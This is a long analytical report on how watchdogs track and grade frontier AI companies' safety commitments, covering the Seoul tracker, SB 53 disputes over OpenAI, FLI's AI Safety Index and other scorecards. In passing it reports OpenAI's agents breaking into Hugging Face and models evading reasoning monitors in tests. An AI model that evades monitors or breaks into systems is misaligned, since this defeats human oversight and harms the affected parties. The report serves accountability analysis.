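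The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. Others may have left the promise unfulfilled by publishing nothing. Ten of the twelve companies that METR listed as having policies in December 2025 were original signatories (all but Magic and NVIDIA). The list omits six of the sixteen original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

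Some promises are so vague that almost no conduct would break them. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable." Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project observed that a company could safely promise nearly anything on those terms, since it would only have to act when doing so suited it. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A tracker should mark such promises as uncheckable, because marking them "kept" would give the company credit for loose wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at SaferAI, addressed this vagueness by using 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve frameworks commit companies to.

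Finally, a company can change a promise without announcing it. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies on secondhand evidence, reports that OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without listing the change in the document's changelog. Trackers need their own copies of company policies to catch such changes, because a changelog may omit them. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it requires companies to publish only "material" changes, and the companies make the first judgment about which changes are material.

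Companies also retreat from their promises openly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, publicly explained why. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An open retreat may be just as bad for safety as a quiet one, but people can discover it without an archive.

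### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, as the signatories' deadline passed. The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

The companies had made eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues group under three aims: better risk management, more accountability and enough openness with outsiders. The most demanding commitments concern risk. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before and during deployment, and to define thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable." It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

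The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project gave many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. But it found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

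The grades reflect how good the policies are as well as whether companies kept their commitments. By the Midas Project's count, six companies had fulfilled every component, yet none of them got better than a B-. A low grade could mean that a company had published nothing, or that it had published something the Midas Project considered weak. Johnston advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, and described them as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The count of ten is more useful to a reader who only wants to know who kept the promise, although it also requires judgment. Johnston wondered whether a policy with a disclaimer like Meta's should count as fulfilling the commitment at all.

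The results disappointed Johnston. Supporters of safety frameworks had hoped for a "race to the top," in which companies would compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but he saw little urgency. Others had hoped that companies would try different safety practices so that governments could write the best ones into law, but he found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

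Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies published and changed their policies, but it is unclear whether the Midas Project still revises the grades. Its findings from 2026 appear on Watchtower, so the Seoul grades are best treated as a snapshot of February 2025. Several are probably out of date. xAI, for example, replaced its draft in August 2025.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

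To produce a score that others could check, Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They applied these to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, making 480 decisions in total. They used only information that the companies had released by the end of 2024, which they found by reading the companies' main documents and, as a supplement, using an AI search tool.

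Two of the four researchers scored every item independently, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 percent. All four discussed the other 117 until they agreed, and they published the final scores with their reasons. An outsider who disputes a score can therefore point to the exact decision, which is much harder with a letter grade.

The average score was 53.3 percent. (The abstract lists 54 percent, but 53.3 matches the group averages in the paper.) OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

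The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. A company got a zero if it did nothing or if it didn't disclose what it did, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. The scores therefore measure documented compliance, and actual compliance could be higher.

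Other scoring choices raised the results. Half of the companies received the points for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either, so the promise did not apply to them. The average on the four labeling indicators was 92.2 percent. Without them, the overall average would fall to about 47 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of child abuse.

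They also rejected some of the companies' own claims. They did not accept Meta's claim that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, because they required sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. They praised Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, which matches each promise to what the company says it has done. Such a page saves a tracker's author a lot of searching, although the author still has to check the claims.

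We can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. A company may have been testing its models and reporting their capabilities anyway. Every company got the point for reporting capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know what a product can do.

### OpenAI and California's SB 53

The White House and Seoul commitments were voluntary, but under SB 53 a tracker's finding can amount to an allegation that a company broke the law. The Midas Project made such an allegation against OpenAI in September 2026.

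On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices matched new legal requirements. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under the California law. It covers four risks: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers from 1 to 3 for rating how dangerous a model is. It also says that it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards "or in other reporting" when a model launches.

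OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported that The Midas Project looked for the tiers and found none for any of the three. The models' system cards also had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, whose main ratings are "High" and "Critical."

| Risk | Tiers in the May framework | Closest rating OpenAI published |
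|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High for GPT-5.6; Critical for Astra |
| CBRN | Three | High for GPT-5.6, on biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Below High for GPT-5.6, on AI self-improvement only |

The allegation varies in strength across the four categories. For cyber offense, OpenAI defines Tier 3 in almost the same terms as "Critical," so a reader who knows Astra is Critical can work out the tier. The omission looks like a labeling failure, and the same is probably true of CBRN. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier because it had not defined any. It had said it was still developing its approach and that monitoring a model after release might work better than testing it beforehand. Still, the framework lists harmful manipulation as a covered risk, which is hard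 to reconcile with a system card that doesn't mention it.

Loss of control is the serious gap. OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. A model reaches Tier 2 if it matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. This evidence bears directly on whether Astra is in Tier 2, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether it is.

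OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. This is a reasonable account of how OpenAI manages risk, and OpenAI had said much the same in May, before anyone accused it. But the newer document is the one OpenAI designated under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework can't fill that gap because it has no category for loss of control as a whole.

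OpenAI has a better defense in its own wording. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable," called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. It may also have assigned tiers internally, though it might still not have published enough. The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI left out something its framework led readers to expect, but it is less clear whether the omission was illegal. If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

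#### The earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had not yet written its newer framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level, and that this activated "the associated safeguards." OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

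The Midas Project argued that the rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had shown no such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

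Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Ambiguity makes a breach harder to prove. Still, the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand seems fair on either reading, because OpenAI wrote the rule and explained its narrower reading only in the system card it released with the model.

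The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston, who said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Their behavior weakens OpenAI's defense for models after GPT-5.3-Codex, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as High in cybersecurity, and by OpenAI's own reading, a High model with long-range autonomy needs the extra safeguards.

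Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But he acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels," and the flaws the agents used may not have included the most severe. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating.

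No authority appears to have acted publicly on either allegation, so nobody with the power to see OpenAI's internal records has publicly tested them. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally give this kind of answer, so it is not evidence for or against the Midas Project's claims.

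### Whether tracking punishes companies that promise more

Suppose one company makes ten precise promises and breaks one, while another makes none. A list of broken promises embarrasses the first and leaves out the second, though the first may well be safer. Companies that expect this have a reason to promise less.

Trackers can avoid much of this by holding every company to the same text. In the Seoul and White House exercises, signatories that published nothing lost points, and the companies with the most detailed safety policies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, scored near the top. A company could still avoid being scored by not signing. The problem is worse when each company writes its own standard, as under SB 53. It was easy to show that xAI had broken its promise because the promise named a test and a number. If xAI had promised only to "consider honesty" before a release, trackers could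 not have shown a violation.

Some evidence suggests that companies write less demanding promises when the promises become binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was far more detailed. According to Gallagher, the new document defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic fully compliant with it because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. OpenAI likewise wrote its May framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

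Both companies were responding to the law, though, and a state prosecutor is a much greater threat than a nonprofit's list. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, its leaders mostly cited competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Trackers may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that they caused Anthropic to drop the pledge.

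Gallagher would rather the companies didn't write the rules. She points to American accounting, where a private expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53 is better for not being prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, so she prefers a specialist body, but none exists for AI.

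In the meantime, a tracker's author could at least give missing promises their own mark. In a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each company, one color could stand for "never promised," another for "promised" and a third for "done." A company would then improve its record by making a promise and improve it again by keeping it. Companies would no longer benefit from staying silent, but they would still get credit for promises alone, and vague promises are easy to make. The more vague promises companies make, the more a watchdog learns by examining their safety practices directly, promised or not.

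## Safety scorecards: how evidence becomes a grade

A scorecard grades what companies do about safety, whether or not they promised to do it. The grades are easy to read and quote, but they depend on judgment as well as evidence. Graders have to decide which practices count, how much weight each one gets, and how to score a company that has published nothing, and these decisions can change a grade as much as the evidence can.

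The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the broadest scorecard for frontier AI companies, in July 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI starts by choosing indicators, which are specific things to look up about every company. The 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities.
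- Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the quality of a company's published policy on severe risks.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (four) covers corporate structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
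- Information Sharing (ten) covers openness about models, risks and incidents, along with lobbying on safety laws.

FLI kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use.

FLI then picked nine companies, based mainly on whether they had models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, on April 11, 2026, and were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, which is new to the index, is the only European company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

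FLI collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. In April it also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about practices they rarely disclose, such as how they use new models internally before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The evidence goes into a grading sheet for each domain. One indicator in the Information Sharing domain, for example, is whether companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. According to the sheet, Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude website and apps, except the parts that describe the model's tools. xAI posts many of its prompts on a public site, and the other seven companies disclose none. A reviewer considers this indicator together with the domain's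 other nine, without assigning it points, and gives each company a letter grade for the whole domain.

Seven outside reviewers assigned the letter grades: five AI researchers, a scholar of AI governance at Oxford, and the head of an advocacy group. FLI gave them a description of each grade. In governance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels," while an F means a company has no credible accountability. The standards are absolute, so every company could get an A or every company could fail. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

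Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so an expert can consider things that a formula would miss. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. This freedom also allows uneven treatment. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral also seek defense partnerships. But reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when they graded Anthropic.

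Individual grades are confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed on a C or were split between A and F. FLI could publish the grades without names, which would show any disagreement and still protect the reviewers.

Missing evidence is a harder problem, as it is for trackers. FLI tried to choose indicators that would show meaningful differences between companies, so it left out some important practices that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on security for model weights. It also assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved."

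Grades are also harder to compare across countries. Chinese companies make few voluntary promises, partly because they are subject to binding rules and government standards instead, so FLI gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law. FLI concluded that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected this regulatory environment, so to some extent they don't measure the companies' own choices.

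### The 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
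| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies did worst on Existential Safety. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. In Risk Assessment, reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model FLI looked at. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous by comparing people who use it with people who don't. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of "broad internal use" of the model by company staff.

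Reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board," because a company that pauses only if its rivals do gives every rival a reason to wait.

Anthropic nevertheless got the highest grade for Safety Frameworks, a B-. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, outside reviews and an officer responsible for carrying it out. The grade reflects both how detailed and how firm a policy is, and Anthropic's detail apparently made up for some lack of firmness. The reviewers' comments are therefore more useful than the grade for judging whether a company would stop.

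These grades also predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they don't reflect how OpenAI's agents behaved or how the company responded.

### Recalculating the scores

The published letters can be turned back into numbers to check FLI's arithmetic. FLI uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letters give

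(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55.

The official score is 2.66. Leaving out Existential Safety, where Anthropic got 1.3, gives 14.0 ÷ 5 = 2.80. The same calculation for all nine companies produces this:

| Company | Official score | Average of six letters | Average without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
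| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

All nine recalculated averages are too low. Some gap is natural, because FLI averages the reviewers' numbers and a letter only approximates the result. But if FLI rounded to the nearest letter, we'd expect some of the averages to be too high and others too low.

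FLI probably rounds down when it converts scores to letters. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the table shows a C+. xAI's 0.65 is just short of a D- (0.7) and counts as an F. If FLI also rounds down domain scores, a C+ in a domain covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and Anthropic's overall score must lie between 2.55 and 2.90. The official 2.66 is in that range, and the other eight scores also fit theirs. Rounding to the nearest letter would limit Meta to 1.26 and Z.ai to 0.82, which are below their official scores.

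Rounding down can make small changes look important, though it is a legitimate convention. The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. In the 2026 table, OpenAI has a C with a downward arrow, although its score fell by only 0.03, to 2.28. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, lowering four or five grades by one step, such as from a C+ to a C, would produce that drop. Elsewhere in the 2026 report, FLI calls the 2.28 a C+.

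Removing Existential Safety, the domain that most directly reflects FLI's own worries, raises every company's average but doesn't change the order of the recalculated scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud appear in reverse order in the last two columns because of rounding, since their official scores differ by only 0.01 points.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) made a scorecard called AI Lab Watch on his own. He listed actions that companies could take to prevent extreme risks, grouped them into seven categories, and used public information to score seven companies. He gave more weight to the actions he thought most important and those that revealed most about a company. He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 but had stopped maintaining it by September, so it doesn't cover what the companies have done since.

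Anthropic scored 70% in the category for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, compared with 52% for Google DeepMind and 35% for OpenAI. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers, or above 8% for preparing for models that scheme against their developers. The rows where every company scored low are probably the most useful part of the table, because they point to problems that none of the companies had solved.

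Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely "judgment calls." Announcing the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly regarded the site as a collection of information. One reader thought it silly to base scores on guesswork and asked what 37 percent would mean. The reply to such complaints was that the numbers convey information that a more cautious design would lose.

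I'm inclined to split the difference.

A score of 37 has no clear meaning by itself, but the gap between a 70 and a 0 in the same category does. Readers could click through to the reasons for each score on the site.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates companies only on what they commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ratings, takes its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

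One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention this, 10 for a bare acknowledgment, 25, 50, 75 or 90 for increasingly full treatment, and 100 for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a commitment such as "we will." Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked their scores. For each of the 780 scores, Stelling and colleagues published the relevant passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that objects to a grade from SaferAI can therefore dispute a particular judgment, which it cannot do with FLI's confidential grades.

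Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would still score only 51, though that is almost three times the median.

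Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This conflict of interest matters because G42 placed third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 could have earned that rank without favoritism, since people who know the criteria can help a company meet them. Readers can also use the published reasoning to check G42's scores one by one. But it would have been better if someone outside SaferAI had scored that framework.

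A framework can score well for having thresholds even if they are set too high to catch anything. A company rated only on its framework also gets credit for a good promise even if it breaks it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share its test results. The ratings are most useful alongside a tracker that checks whether companies did what they wrote.

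The scores also assess Anthropic's May 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, so the 34 percent doesn't apply to its current one. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Where the rankings differ

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
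| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 5% |

The AI Lab Watch column is a plain average of the seven categories and does not use Stein-Perlman's weights. For Google DeepMind and Meta, this average matches the official overall scores that Stelling and colleagues quote.

Anthropic leads all three scorecards, but the order below it depends on what each one measures. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the other two put Meta far behind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework commits it to more explicit modeling of how a risk could turn into a disaster and to more detailed monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." But Google DeepMind publishes much more safety research, which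 AI Lab Watch weights heavily and SaferAI doesn't count. The one-point difference is trivial, so Meta roughly equals Google DeepMind on written commitments, and it trails badly on almost everything else.

AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, unlike the other two scorecards. That lead comes entirely from the planning category, in which Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26 and OpenAI 0. Without that category, OpenAI would be slightly ahead in the unweighted average.

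The three scorecards' agreement on Anthropic is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of research for Existential Safety. Different people did the grading, but any gaps in the shared evidence could have affected all three scorecards.

### Objections to the index

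#### Open-weight models

Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. It said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in secret what is safe for everybody.

Some indicators do work against companies that release their models' weights. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (further training), which nobody can prevent once the weights are public. The benchmarks also test a model without the controls a business might add, though a criminal who downloads the model won't add any. The index also gives no credit for spreading power more widely, and FLI lists the concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks miss.

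Mistral's objection is reasonable as a criticism of a few indicators, but it mostly concerns Current Harms and explains little of the company's grade. If Mistral had matched Anthropic's B- in that domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.45, to 0.78, moving it from ninth place to seventh but still leaving it with a D-. Mistral also got an F for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Governance. A company that releases its weights can still test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for Current Harms.

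#### Reviewers who share a view of the risk

Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those reviewers are open about their concerns. On the web version of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous," and Stuart Russell says the companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

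FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it concedes that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments." The recalculation above is somewhat reassuring because the ranking holds without the Existential Safety domain, but the same outlook affects other domains. In Information Sharing, companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and reviewers criticized Mistral for dismissing those risks. A company that sincerely believes the danger is exaggerated will lose points for saying so, no matter how carefully it tests its models.

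Whether that is unfair depends on whether the danger is real, which a scorecard can't determine. Readers who share the reviewers' concerns can largely accept the grades, while those who don't would do better to look at FLI's grading sheets, which list the evidence separately from the grades. Adding a reviewer who doubts the existential risk but takes ordinary product safety seriously would show how much the panel's outlook affects the grades.

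#### Points for cooperating and agreeing with FLI

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern FLI itself. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that FLI had recruited public figures to sign the statement.

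The survey indicator is easier to defend because FLI publishes the answers, so a company that responds has told the public something. But responding also counts twice, because the answers supply evidence for other indicators. The statement indicator measures whether a company agrees with a policy that FLI is campaigning for, and a company could be very open about its risks without wanting a ban.

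These two indicators probably have little effect on the grades. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, each would be worth a tenth of one domain, or a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points on one of them and about 0.13 on both. That couldn't close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could change the order of companies with close scores. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. FLI found only a handful of staff signatures from the three leading companies, and none from their leadership.

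FLI could drop the statement from the index at little cost. Keeping it gives critics an easy argument that the grades reward loyalty.

#### A reviewer whose group has opposed OpenAI

Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded and leads Encode, which has opposed OpenAI in court. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, which Encode sponsored. FLI says it selected reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the biography in its report describes Encode's advocacy and doesn't mention its dispute with OpenAI.

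Nothing suggests that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly, but the grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and she gave OpenAI one letter less than it deserved each time, she would have lowered its overall score by a seventh of a point, or 0.14. Without that reduction, OpenAI would have scored 2.42 and received a C+, but it would still have come second. To keep OpenAI out of first place, she would have had to mark it down by nearly three letters in every domain. Her influence would be larger in any domain that fewer people graded.

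FLI could have avoided the problem by having Revanur skip OpenAI, or at least by disclosing the dispute beside her name.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

Grades could influence companies by affecting their reputation. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies respond to public assessments particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They also warn that a company may make impressive promises in response, mainly for show.

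The best-known study of whether ratings change how companies behave is about environmental ratings. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred American companies after an agency that rated environmental records for socially conscious investors expanded its coverage. This let the researchers compare newly rated companies with unrated ones. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

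If AI companies behaved the same way, the worst-rated ones would make the easy improvements first, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. So far, that doesn't seem to be happening. The four companies that ignored FLI's survey in 2026 were the four with the lowest scores. Not answering probably lowered their scores somewhat, but they evidently didn't think a better grade was worth the effort of completing the survey.

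Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, is more optimistic. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, whereas at first they showed little or no interest. In December 2025 he had told Kulp that companies were taking the index more seriously, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy. Tegmark is promoting his own project, but he may also know about conversations that outsiders don't. Participation has not grown recently, though. Five of eight companies answered in the winter of 2025 and five of nine in 2026, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

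Most companies' scores rose in the year after the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI went from 2.10 to 2.28, Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01, and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32. Anthropic barely moved, from 2.64 to 2.66, and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers during that year, so small differences are hard to interpret.

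Even a real improvement might have other causes. California's SB 53 took effect during that year, and FLI itself links the companies' newer frameworks to approaching American and European deadlines. At Meta, reviewers linked a more serious attitude toward advanced AI to a change of leadership. Chatterji and Toffel could compare rated companies with unrated ones, but the AI Safety Index covers nearly every leading developer, so it has no good comparison group. They also had a measure of pollution separate from the ratings, whereas the main evidence that AI companies have improved is a higher grade in the next edition.

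FLI's own recommendations could provide better evidence of the index's influence. In 2026, for example, it told OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group and told Anthropic to restore its pause pledge. If companies carry out several such recommendations soon after publication, without any law requiring them to, it will be fair to give the index some of the credit. The record on pause pledges is discouraging, because four of the companies FLI grades weakened theirs while it was grading them.

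## Whistleblower support: advice, lawyers and money for insiders

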